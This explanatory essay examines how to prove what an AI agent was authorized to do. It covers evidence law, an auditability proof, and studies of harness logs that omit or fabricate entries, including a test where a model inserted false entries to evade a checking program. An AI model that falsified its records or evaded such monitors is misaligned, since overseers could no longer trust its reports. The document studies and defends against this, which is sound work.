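In a newer case that concerns developers directly, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about safety. A ruling could clarify what precautions developers owe the public, but it would be less useful to the furniture maker, whose complaint is that an ordinary assistant sent the wrong attachment.

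Kolt doubts that conventional incentives and enforcement will work well on AI agents, because agents act quickly and at scale and their decisions are hard to interpret. Penalties can still influence the companies that build and use them. If the contractor must pay for unauthorized disclosures, it has a reason to restrict the agent's access to files, and it can seek a contribution from the developer if the model failed to follow a clear instruction. The contractor therefore seems the best party to hold liable first for a loss like this one. However, its contract with the furniture maker may assign the loss differently, and a small contractor may be unable to pay.

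## Why an agent's own logs cannot prove its mandate

The contractor would have a strong defence if it could prove that the furniture maker had allowed the email. The nearest evidence is the AI agent's own log. Suppose the log contains the line "sales manager approved sending price schedule", timestamped a few minutes before the email. The contractor runs the harness that wrote that line.

### What a human agent's word proves

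Courts have long dealt with people whose main evidence of authority is their own claim to have it. In 1929, the Texas Court of Appeals quoted the legal writer Mechem for the rule that an agent's authority must come from some word or act of the principal, and that an agent "cannot confer authority upon himself". The Texas Supreme Court applied the rule in *Gaines v. Kelly* (2007), where it said that a supposed agent's own statements, without other evidence, prove neither that he was an agent nor how far his authority went.

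US federal courts have a more detailed rule, Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence (*Article VIII. Hearsay*, 2013). Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Judges usually exclude it, partly because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801(d)(2) allows certain statements that one party offers against the other, including those the other party's agent or employee made, during that relationship, about a matter within the scope of their work.

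Suppose the contractor's employee wrote to the retail chain, "The furniture maker has authorized me to quote you these prices," and the chain now sues the furniture maker and offers the message as evidence. To admit it under this rule, the judge must decide whether the employee was speaking as the maker's agent. The message "must be considered but does not by itself establish" that relationship or its scope. A 1997 committee note says the judge must also consider the surrounding circumstances, such as who made the statement, its context, and any evidence supporting it.

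The rule therefore lets a judge consider the message but not rely on it alone. According to an evidence textbook on vLex, a legal database, the common law was stricter and required independent proof of the agent's authority to speak, a position the 1997 amendment rejected. The amended wording was still in the U.S. Code's *Rule 801* in April 2026. The rule governs only whether the court may use the statement against the principal. The chain would still have to prove at trial that the employee had authority to offer those prices.

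Even a casual remark can be useful evidence. In a case against Burger King, a federal appeals court (Fifth Circuit, 1995) let the plaintiffs use what an employee had said at the scene of an accident as evidence that he had been acting within the scope of his employment. The decision came two years before the amendment, so a court today would also look for evidence besides the remark.

In *First Annapolis Bancorp, Inc. v. United States*, the government could not supply that further proof. It wanted to use what Edward Wayson, an attorney who had since died, had told potential shareholders about an investment and his role at First Annapolis. After hearing all the evidence about his role, the court found that the government had not proved he was the company's agent for shareholder loans, so his statements did not count as the company's own.

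If Wayson had been alive, he could have testified. In a dispute over house repairs, the Arkansas courts held that an agent's declarations cannot prove agency but the agent's testimony can. They added that merely exercising authority does not prove it. A witness speaks under oath and faces cross-examination, and an AI agent can do neither. Anyone can ask its model about the email afterwards, but the model will produce new text from whatever records it receives.

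The contractor might still get the log admitted. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, so that definition may not cover a line that software writes automatically. Rule 803(6) also admits records that an organization makes routinely at the time of an event, unless their source or preparation makes them seem untrustworthy. Some legal systems have presumed that computers work properly. But a judge who admits the log must still decide how much it proves.

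The log could easily do the contractor more harm than good. The committee notes to *Rule 801* of the Federal Rules of Evidence explain that an opponent may use a company's books against it, and that such evidence needs no guarantee of trustworthiness. An entry showing that the agent had no permission would therefore damage the contractor's case, but if an entry showed an approval, the opponent could object that the contractor's own software wrote it.

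### Two histories with the same log

A more careful log would not remove this objection. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that, under stated assumptions, an audited party's own records can never be enough to show that all its actions complied with a policy. There are three possible verdicts on such a claim: the evidence supports it, the evidence contradicts it, or the claim is undecidable. The proof depends on these assumptions:

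- The audited party is the AI agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action that it did not take.
- Independent writers keep other records. One might be a mail gateway, a server outside the agent's control that every outgoing email must pass through. Another might be an authorization server run by a different team. They record accurately whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
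- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder really gave it.

Zhao calls a method that judges claims using only the records it reads sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one. The central lemma is that if two possible histories leave those records identical, and the claim is true in one history and false in the other, a sound method must return "undecidable" in both.

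Suppose the claim is that the agent sent nothing without a grant, and the furniture maker had issued grants for two emails, each sending the catalogue to a particular shop. If the agent sent three emails, the claim is false, because at least one of them had no grant.

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sent | Catalogue to the first shop; catalogue to the second shop | The same two emails, and the price schedule to the chain |
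| What the agent's log contains | Catalogue to the first shop; catalogue to the second shop | Catalogue to the first shop; catalogue to the second shop |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |

The log contains the same two entries in both histories, so an examiner who reads only the log must give the same answer in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so an examiner who must never be wrong can only answer "undecidable".

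The argument also applies to a log of ten thousand authorized emails, because the agent may have sent one more that the log omits. The omission need not be dishonest, since a harness that crashes after sending an email but before recording it leaves the same log as one designed to omit it.

Zhao's corollary concerns coverage, meaning whether the records would include every relevant action. If a forbidden action could have happened without changing any independent record, nobody can soundly support a claim of full compliance. A more detailed log from the same harness would not help. The examiner needs other evidence that rules out an unrecorded breach, such as the gateway's list of deliveries.

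Another corollary applies when a policy requires a person to approve each action together with the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient and attachment. If no independent record shows such an approval, all the records could be the same even if nobody gave it. The contractor's line about the sales manager has this weakness, because the harness could have written it after a real approval, after misreading a vague one, or after none.

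Some of the assumptions are unrealistic, but relaxing them would not help the contractor. If agents can also invent actions, or if gateways make mistakes, more histories fit the same records and compliance becomes harder to prove. Breach also becomes harder to prove, because an entry in the agent's log no longer establishes that the agent acted.

### One claim and five states of evidence

Zhao illustrates the method with a firm whose AI agent reads a folder of documents, summarizes them and emails them to people. Zhao invented the records for teaching and did not run an agent, so the example does not show how often such problems occur.

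The firm says that a person approves every external email. Nobody can check that claim without knowing which policy and period it covers, which records would settle it and who writes those records. Zhao therefore narrows it to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, the authorization server must hold a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out, but one approval may cover several documents for the same recipient.

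In state A, the auditor has only the agent's settings. The settings include an approval step and let the agent email any address, although its task involves one outside lawyer. The auditor cannot decide the claim because the settings do not record what the agent sent.

In state B, three records agree about one email of 4 March. The authorization server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent's log lists that grant, and the gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and hash. This email complied with P-7, but the claim about March cannot be decided until someone has matched all the other deliveries to grants.

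State C concerns an email of 6 March to a press address. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed it in the chat window but doesn't identify a grant. The authorization server's log covers the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant and contains none for this email, so the claim is contradicted. The user may well have wanted the email sent, but the agent's record of a click is not the grant that P-7 required.

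In state D, the agent's log names no grant for another email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The claim that this email complied is undecidable, and so is the claim about March if the auditor sets state C aside. Zhao considers reporting a breach here an error, because the grant may have existed. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

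In state E, the agent's signed log passes every technical check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The server holds no matching grant. Without another record of who sent the fourth email, no one can determine whether the agent broke the policy. Apart from state C, the same would be true of the claim about March.

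Zhao has not tested the method. To test it, researchers would plant known breaches in complete records, remove some of those records, and measure how often auditors reached the right verdict.

### What signatures and hash chains show

The log in state E passed its checks because they test whether anyone has changed the entries. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before. For three entries *e₁*, *e₂* and *e₃*, the software computes *h₁* = *H*(*e₁*), *h₂* = *H*(*h₁*, *e₂*) and *h₃* = *H*(*h₂*, *e₃*), where *H* is the hash function. If somebody later edits *e₁*, all three hashes stop matching. A digital signature on *h₃* shows that someone with the signing key vouched for the whole sequence.

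If the contractor holds that key, it can edit the first entry, recalculate all three hashes and sign the new result. To let the furniture maker detect such a change, the contractor could deposit *h₃* with an outside party each evening. An edited log would no longer match this deposited value, which is called a checkpoint.

The checkpoint does not guarantee that the entries are true or that the log is complete. If the harness wrote that the sales manager had approved the price schedule when the manager had not, the chain preserves the false entry just as it would a true one. If the agent sent the schedule without recording it, the hashes all still match because the software computed them from the other entries.

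Zhao's remaining corollary generalizes this. If a forbidden action could have occurred without changing any independent record of what the agent did, then signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the agent's own entries cannot justify a verdict of "supported", because an omitted action affects none of them. Zhao also cites the *Hearsay* experiment, in which a hash chain over a harness's own log detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.

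Auditors of company accounts distinguish *occurrence* from *completeness*, a distinction that a signed log tends to blur. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened, and completeness means that the log includes every event. To test completeness, auditors start from an outside source, such as a confirmation from a customer, and look for the matching entry in the books. An auditor who starts from the books cannot find what the company left out. Starting from the gateway's four deliveries exposed the gap in state E, which checking the agent's three entries alone would not have done.

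The officials of ward five in Lewiston could have sealed a fraudulent return as securely as an honest one. The seal would have shown only that nobody had altered the count after the officials wrote it down.

### Why a breach is easier to prove than compliance

State C required one email and one complete list of grants. The agent broke the policy in every history that fits both, so the auditor could reject the claim about March on that evidence alone. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery to a grant and be confident that no email could bypass the gateway. Zhao describes the coverage and authorization requirements as necessary, so meeting them does not guarantee that the claim is true.

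This difference affects what a court or customer can reasonably ask an agent's deployer to prove. If the furniture maker asks who authorized the email to the retail chain, the contractor could answer with one grant naming the chain and the price schedule. If the furniture maker asks for proof that the agent has never disclosed a confidential price, the contractor must account for every email and every other way the agent could have shared a file.

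Quo warranto places the lighter of these demands on an officeholder. David Andrews of Kickapoo had to prove that he was a citizen, which depended on one naturalization. He did not have to prove that everything he had done as supervisor was lawful. If Illinois had required that, an honest supervisor with excellent records might have failed. Likewise, a deployer that must prove its agent's mandate is in a much better position if the duty applies to particular actions.

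Good records are not enough to settle every such question. A computer can check P-7 by comparing recipients, files and times, but a policy that the agent must "send only what the customer needs" depends on what a document means and what the customer needed it for. Even perfect records for P-7 would not show whether the person who approved a grant understood it.

### When the record is silent

Zhao does not settle who should lose when the records leave a claim undecidable, or whether a gap in the records should ever count as a breach. An auditor can leave such a claim open and name the missing record, but a court has to decide, so whoever bears the burden of proof loses. If nobody produces further evidence, who bears that burden affects the outcome for only some of the firm's emails.

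| Email | Zhao's finding | If a challenger must prove a breach | If the firm must prove permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| State B: all three records agree | Complied | Firm wins | Firm wins |
| State C: no grant in a complete list | Breach | Firm loses | Firm loses |
| State D: list of grants lost | Undecidable | Firm wins | Firm loses |
| State E: email missing from the agent's log | Undecidable | Firm wins | Depends on who must prove that the agent sent it |

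In state D, under the ordinary burden, a firm that lost its list of grants would win, while a firm that preserved a complete list, revealing that a grant was missing, would lose. Firms would then have an incentive to keep as few records as possible. Placing the burden on the deployer removes that incentive, and the deployer is usually the party best able to keep the records safe.

The reversal would also catch firms whose only fault was losing a file. Andrews may have been a citizen, and the absence of any record of his father's naturalization did not prove otherwise. An AI agent's deployer deserves less sympathy than someone looking for decades-old papers, unless the challenger waits ten years to ask. Requiring firms to keep records for a fixed period, and barring challenges after it ends, would reduce this unfairness.

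American evidence law lets a missing record count as evidence only under certain conditions. Under Rule 803(7) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party may use the absence of an entry to prove that something did not happen if the organization regularly kept records of that kind and nothing suggests that the source is untrustworthy. Rule 803(10) similarly lets a public office certify that a diligent search found no record.

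This test distinguishes the two cases of a missing grant. In state C, the server recorded every grant, so a missing record is good evidence that nobody issued one. In state D, the lost log explains the missing record equally well. Doblada's letter helped him in the Philippines because it similarly showed that the official files were incomplete.

A court could respond to state D by shifting only the burden of production to the firm. The firm would have to produce other evidence of approval, such as the notification on the approver's phone, and the challenger would still have to persuade the judge. A firm with no such evidence would lose, but one with a plausible substitute for the lost log would not lose merely because doubt remained.

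Lawyers sometimes treat a person's silence as an admission, on the theory that people protest when they hear something untrue about themselves. Under the committee notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, judges assess this by how people probably behave. No comparable theory explains a gap in a log, so a judge would need to know whether the software would have recorded the event if it had occurred, and who could have deleted the entry.

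State E shows a difference from quo warranto. Nobody doubted that Andrews was acting as supervisor, so the court could begin with his right to the post. The firm can reasonably ask for some evidence that its agent sent the fourth email before having to prove a grant. The gateway's record of the account is some evidence, but it is weak if employees use the same account.

Reversing the burden also does not help with an action that nobody has discovered. If the agent sent the price schedule without logging it and the chain kept quiet, the furniture maker would see nothing suspicious in its own records and would not know to ask for a grant.

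### What logging rules require

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to keep logs automatically for as long as it exists. The duty begins on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. According to the National Law Review, Annex III includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, while the later date covers AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The Annex III duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to postpone them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight.

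The records in the European Commission's text of *Article 12* are meant for identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for records of remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance. Those records must include the times of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

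Article 12 does not require a record of who authorized an action, and it does not require anyone independent to write the log. The article would probably not apply to the furniture maker's correspondence, since answering shops' emails is not an obvious high-risk use.

The IETF draft comes closer to the question of mandate. It describes an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS, meaning all the components that establish an agent's identity and permissions. Kasselman and colleagues require durable, tamper-evident audit logs that let someone reconstruct what an agent did and under what authority. Each log must cover at least seven things:

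- the agent's identifier
- the user or system that delegated the task, if there was one
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time and an identifier that links related records
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, with its cause

Zhao points out that this minimum omits the details that determine an action's effect. A log of the email to the retail chain could satisfy the draft by recording only that the contractor's agent asked the mail service to send an email for the furniture maker at a certain time, and that the service allowed it. The log would not have to name the chain or the price schedule, so the entry would look the same if the agent had sent the catalogue to a different shop.

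The draft is also unfinished, and its requirements bind only those who choose to implement it. Kasselman and colleagues let each deployment decide what its authorization policy says and what counts as compliance. They recommend comparing events across agents, tools and services, which could expose an unlogged email, but they do not require a separate party to record each important action. Zhao proposes that standards name such a party, called a "second writer", and require a record of the exact details each approval covers.

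Neither Article 12 nor the draft specifies the consequence of a missing entry. A firm that lost an hour of grant records might have broken a duty to keep them, but a court would still have to decide whether to treat the emails the agent sent during that hour as authorized.

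## What an independent record adds

In Zhao's invented example, a mail gateway's list of deliveries revealed an email missing from the agent's log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used working agents to study how often real logs leave things out and how well a second record exposes the gaps.

### What agent software records about itself

A study first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to see whether an outsider could check a framework's record without trusting the software that wrote it. None kept a record that could be checked this way. The best three kept logs that only the framework itself wrote, and one of them added a checksum that it had also calculated.

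A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company also found that none of the sixteen frameworks passed, and it disagreed about only one, to which it gave partial credit. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code. It also would not show whether a company using one of these frameworks has added its own gateway.

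One of the frameworks, SWE-agent, loses part of its record even when no one tampers with it. It accepts only one tool call at a time, so when the model sent three in a single reply during one run, SWE-agent refused the reply and asked for one call. The saved record omitted the three calls and the refusal, and nothing in it indicated a gap.

In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's records omitted 37 of 412 tool calls, with at least one missing in 19 of the runs. SWE-agent had refused 21 of those calls because they arrived together and 14 because they contained a setting it rejects. Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two. The refused calls changed nothing outside the program, but an attempt can still matter in a dispute about a mandate. The furniture maker, for example, would want to know if the contractor's agent had first tried to send the retail chain the whole price folder.

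Across 365 unaltered records from several harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

Public descriptions of agents also cover monitoring more often than independent checks. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 research papers, manuals and other documents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records for monitoring, but only 4 clearly showed an independent check of the agent's work. They chose technically detailed documents and could not see undisclosed controls, so these counts do not measure how common such checks are.

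### What readers can tell from one record

To test what a careful reader can learn from a harness's record, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses carry out fourteen small programming tasks. Eight tasks reproduced faults from real incidents, such as a "dry run" option that changed files anyway. The other six came from a standard collection of software repairs. Each harness did every task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs of at most seven minutes each. They later added 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and, on only three of the harnesses, 84 runs with GPT-5.5.

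Three models and a panel of volunteers read records from the first 140 runs. Each reader also received the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes. The models had to name the fault and quote the passages that supported their answers.

Readers also had to judge whether a record had been altered, so Dai and colleagues removed, changed or invented one entry in each of 115 records. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5 could not reliably tell the altered version from the original when it saw them side by side.

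| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged unaltered records | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 87% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% | 96% | 41% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% | Not measured | Not measured |

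The records clearly helped the models find the fault, since they named it in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. The scores may be a little generous, because three people who marked a sample of the answers were stricter than the models that did the official marking.

Readers were much worse at noticing alterations. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged the most altered records, but it also flagged two in five unaltered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best balance, but even its flags would often be wrong in practice. If an auditor gave it 1,000 records, 50 of them altered, then at the rates in the table it would flag about 25 altered records and nearly 50 unaltered ones.

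The models also overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A passage counted as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words, including a tool's output that the harness had saved. This standard is lenient because the harness could have changed that output. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would overrate its evidence there by at least 10 points, and it did so by 30.

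Another test used a harness that left out one of its model's replies. Asked whether each record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones. It rejected all 14 records in which the harness had added a false report that all the tests passed. But when asked only what had happened, it quoted the false report as the agent's own account every time.

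A judge with only the contractor's log would have similar difficulty. The people on the panel detected fewer alterations than any of the models did.

### Comparing two records in both directions

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second record, which they call a ledger, that the harness cannot edit. A harness has to communicate with its model and has to act on the computer, so they recorded what happened at both points:

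1. The harness reaches its model only through a proxy, a program that passes on every request and reply and keeps a copy.
2. A monitor outside the harness records every program that the harness starts and every file it changes.
3. Separate software writes this information to the ledger. The rows form a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest one.
4. After the run, a program divides the ledger's messages and the harness's record into units. A unit is a piece of the model's text, the details of a tool call, or a tool's output.
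5. The program looks for each ledger unit in the harness's record. A unit that is missing there is an omission.
6. The program looks for each unit of the harness's record in the ledger. A unit that is missing there is a fabrication or a rewritten entry.

Suppose the ledger contains messages A, B and C, while the harness's record contains A, C and D. Searching the record for the ledger's messages shows that B is missing, and searching the ledger for the record's messages shows that D never passed through the proxy. The harness may have dropped B and invented D, or rewritten B as D. If the program searched in only one direction, it would miss either the omission or the fabrication.

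A harness may legitimately write some text of its own, such as an error message, so some record formats need exemptions for such text. Dai and colleagues defined these exemptions by an entry's place in the record and its relation to other entries, because if they had exempted particular wording, a harness could have hidden a false entry by copying it.

Dai and colleagues left the comparison to a program because readers had proved poor at noticing false records and at judging their own evidence. In the first 140 runs, giving readers the ledger as well barely changed how often they named the fault. The researchers did not test whether readers with both records would notice more alterations.

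### How well the comparison worked

The most demanding test used the GPT-5.5 runs, for which Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. An earlier test used records from the DeepSeek runs. In both tests, the program received one version of a record at a time, as an auditor would.

| Result | GPT-5.5 runs | DeepSeek runs |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 29 of 30 | 43 of 44 |
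| Rewritten entries found | 16 of 17 | 28 of 28 |
| Fabrications found | 19 of 19 | 38 of 43 |
| All alterations found | 64 of 66 | 109 of 115 |
| False alarms on unaltered records | 0 of 84 | 1 of 115 with every exemption; 37 of 115 with only those named in advance |

The program also correctly reported omissions in 15 of the 84 unaltered GPT-5.5 records. SWE-agent had dropped tool calls in those runs.

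The false-alarm rate for the DeepSeek runs is less reliable, because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exemptions after seeing the records. Most of the 37 false alarms happened because the last output of a run never went back to the model, so the proxy had no copy of it.

To check whether the program raised few false alarms only because it rarely flagged anything, Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from the wrong runs. The program flagged all 199. They later tested two more harnesses with GPT-5.5 under the same rules. The program found 52 of 56 alterations and raised no false alarms in 56 unaltered records.

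Some of the misses result from gaps in what the ledger covers. One alteration changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a run's last output, which the proxy never saw. The monitor could show that the test program had reported a failure, but it did not keep the text. The checking program also does not check the prompts a harness writes, so it would miss a false entry there.

Dai and colleagues then gave a model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that the program would miss. The program caught all 65 entries that contained new text but missed all 35 that repeated something genuine, because it checked only whether the text appeared in the ledger, not how many times. They revised the program after this first round, and it caught all 50 entries in the second. However, the revised program also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness. A repeated entry could matter in a dispute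 about permission, because a copy of one real approval might seem to cover a second email.

A harness can also give its own model false results. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues arranged for any failing test result to be changed to a pass before it reached either the model or the record. A result was changed in 11 of those runs. The proxy's copy showed the false pass, but the monitor had recorded the test program's real result, which exposed all 11 cases, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

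All of this took place during short programming tasks in a closed environment. An agent that answers shops' emails would need a different monitor, probably a mail gateway, and nobody has yet measured how well the comparison works in that setting.

### Records of actions and records of permission

If the agent's model did write the line in the contractor's log about the sales manager's approval, the ledger would contain the same line. The match would prove that the model produced those words, but the manager might never have approved anything. Dai and colleagues made this distinction when scoring evidence: "a witness to the saying is not a witness to the said".

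An independent record of emails therefore resolves only part of the furniture maker's complaint. It proves that the agent sent the price schedule, which the contractor does not deny. The parties disagree about whether the agent had permission to send it, so they also need a complete list of grants from an authorization server that the contractor cannot edit.

Zhao recommends giving each email an identifier that also appears in the other logs, so that an auditor can match the entries. Zhao also suggests having the gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email, so that it would stop unauthorized emails as well as provide evidence about them.

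### Who could have altered the record

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have falsified it undetected. In its scheme, the operator runs the agent and the provider supplies the service behind it.

| Grade | Kind of record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, its operator or host, or the provider |
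| 1 | An ordinary log that the provider controls | The operator or host, or the provider |
| 2 | Signed entries whose hashes an outside witness holds | The provider, by inventing an entry before committing it to the log |
| 3 | Entries from software that secure hardware has verified | Someone who has compromised the secure hardware |

A conclusion gets the grade of the weakest record it depends on. Suppose the mail gateway's list gets a 2, but the grants are in an ordinary database that the contractor can edit, which gets a 1. A finding that no grant covered the email depends on both records, so it also gets a 1.

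A record with a high grade can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of public web addresses with software that stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. The company had to exclude 74 addresses whose readings were exactly that size, because those readings might have contained only the beginning of the contents. A signature on such a reading would still be valid. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each record to state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out and why. For the mail gateway, this would mean naming the accounts and hours that its list covers.

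They also grade auditors on who controls them and whether they share a model or other software with the agent. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a regulator's own auditor gets a 0 if it uses the agent's model and relies on the agent's account of itself.

They calculated their percentages from assumed parameters and measured no real agent. For example, they calculate that an internal team using a second agent from the same model family would find and report 5.9% of the faults that leave a trace in the logs but that the first agent missed. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a shared cause, so the second agent catches about 9.9% of what the first one missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what it catches, which gives about 5.9%. With other values they consider plausible, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%.

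### Attested execution

The top grade requires attested execution, in which hardware provides evidence of which software is running on it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the usual basis for this, a trusted execution environment, which is an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the computer. The hardware measures the program and signs the result, so someone elsewhere can check that the expected program is running unmodified.

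*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares an agent's own log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. Attested hardware is more like a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

In a small test, Sokolov linked an agent's recorded result to a signed measurement of the computer and the model. The checking software accepted the genuine measurement and detected a change to the model's measurement, an old measurement presented as new, and a forged result. The test used a software imitation of the security chip and an invented action, so it shows that the method can work but not that real hardware would withstand an attack.

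*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies attested execution to safety checks. A publicly known program runs in the secure environment and checks everything that enters or leaves a private agent. Each response comes with a signed statement containing a hash of the request and the response, so the user can confirm, without seeing how the agent works, that the check ran. A contractor might prove in a similar way that its agent's emails had gone through a permission check.

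Attested execution would not have prevented the gaps in SWE-agent's records. The program leaves refused calls out of its records as designed, and Dai and colleagues ran it unmodified, so the hardware would have confirmed that the expected program was running. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that an attested agent can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing, and that attested execution is usually unavailable for models that companies use through a cloud service.

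Attestation also doesn't show whether anybody authorized an action. Sokolov therefore proposes two verdicts for each action, one on whether somebody authorized it and one on whether the computer was in the state its operator claimed. An action could pass the first and fail the second if it had a valid approval but the operator had secretly replaced the model. Anyone who relies on the second verdict has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the party that checks the measurements.

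### The costs of a second record

The computing overhead is small. In the GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, the ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked. Dai and colleagues' implementation used 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step and the ledger kept each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call.

Ensuring that the second record captures every action is harder. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the proxy, and no connection bypassed it. An office has more exits. The contractor's agent could paste the price schedule into a web form or put it in a folder the retail chain can open, and a mail gateway would record neither. The contractor would have to block those routes or record them too.

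The second record is also less convincing if the same company runs it. In Dai and colleagues' design, the harness cannot change old rows in the ledger, but the database owner could remove that protection, so they assume an honest operator. To check that assumption, they obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, and every copy matched the ledger. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

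Zhao's model allows different teams within one firm to keep the records. This protects reasonably well against a faulty agent but less well against a dishonest firm. The furniture maker may run its own mail server, in which case the contractor could not alter the list of emails. But the maker is the contractor's opponent and has its own reasons to alter the list. A daily checkpoint held by an outside party would let the contractor detect later changes.

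A second record also creates privacy problems. A proxy that copies everything the model reads would keep the shops' emails and the confidential price schedule, giving a thief another place to find them. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a full record can expose sensitive information, while a short summary may leave out what someone needs to challenge a decision. They suggest giving auditors, users and other affected people different views of the same record.

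Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that better evidence usually means keeping more records for longer. They would add tamper protection only to the records that a conclusion depends on. Zhao would similarly have the second writer keep only the details needed to judge whether the agent followed its policy, and would limit who can see them and for how long. For the price schedule, those details might be the recipient, the time, the attachment's hash and the matching grant.

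A company could also keep the hashes permanently and delete the emails after a fixed period. If the chain later produced its copy of the schedule, the hash would confirm that it was the file the agent had sent. But if nobody had kept the chain's original message, a judge could not see what the chain had asked for, which might be the best evidence of whether the agent needed to send confidential prices.

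## What payment disputes and the Post Office cases show

Banks and their customers have argued for decades over payments that a computer recorded and the customer denies authorizing. In the United States and the European Union, the bank generally has to prove that the customer authorized the payment. English criminal courts took almost the opposite approach to the Post Office's accounting system and convicted hundreds of local postmasters on records that turned out to be unreliable.

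### The American rule

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit-card payments and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. If a customer disputes a transfer, "the burden of proof is upon the financial institution" to show that the customer authorized it, according to the text on the US government's GovInfo site. Congress appears not to have changed this provision as of late 2026.

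Under another section on GovInfo, a bank statement showing a transfer to someone else is prima facie proof that the transfer took place, but not that the customer agreed to it. Under a further section on GovInfo, a bank that rejects a complaint without a good-faith investigation or reasonable grounds may owe triple damages.

When a thief uses a lost or stolen card, the customer's share of the loss depends on how soon the customer tells the bank. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, puts the limit at $50 for someone who reports within two business days of discovering that the card is missing. The limit rises to $500 for someone who reports later but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the theft. After that, the customer may be liable for all further transfers that an earlier report would have prevented.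 Carelessness does not raise these limits, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card.

The customer has much less protection after willingly giving someone the card. Under an official interpretation reprinted in *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, a customer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given, unless the customer has already told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Someone who lends a card to a cousin for groceries may therefore have to pay for a television the cousin buys with it, even though the customer might owe only $50 if the card had been lost with the PIN written on it.

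An AI agent that overspends is more like the cousin than the thief. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the law presumes a transfer authorized if the customer supplied the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the customer intended. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats the question as open. The interpretation refers to "a person", which software is not, but the regulation counts companies as persons, so a bank could argue that a customer who typed card details into a company's shopping agent gave them to the company. That argument is weaker if the agent runs on the customer's own computer and no other company holds the details.

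Credit cards come under a different law. The card issuer must again prove authorization, but it can do so by showing that whoever made the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions, though the cardholder may also be able to dispute the purchase itself.

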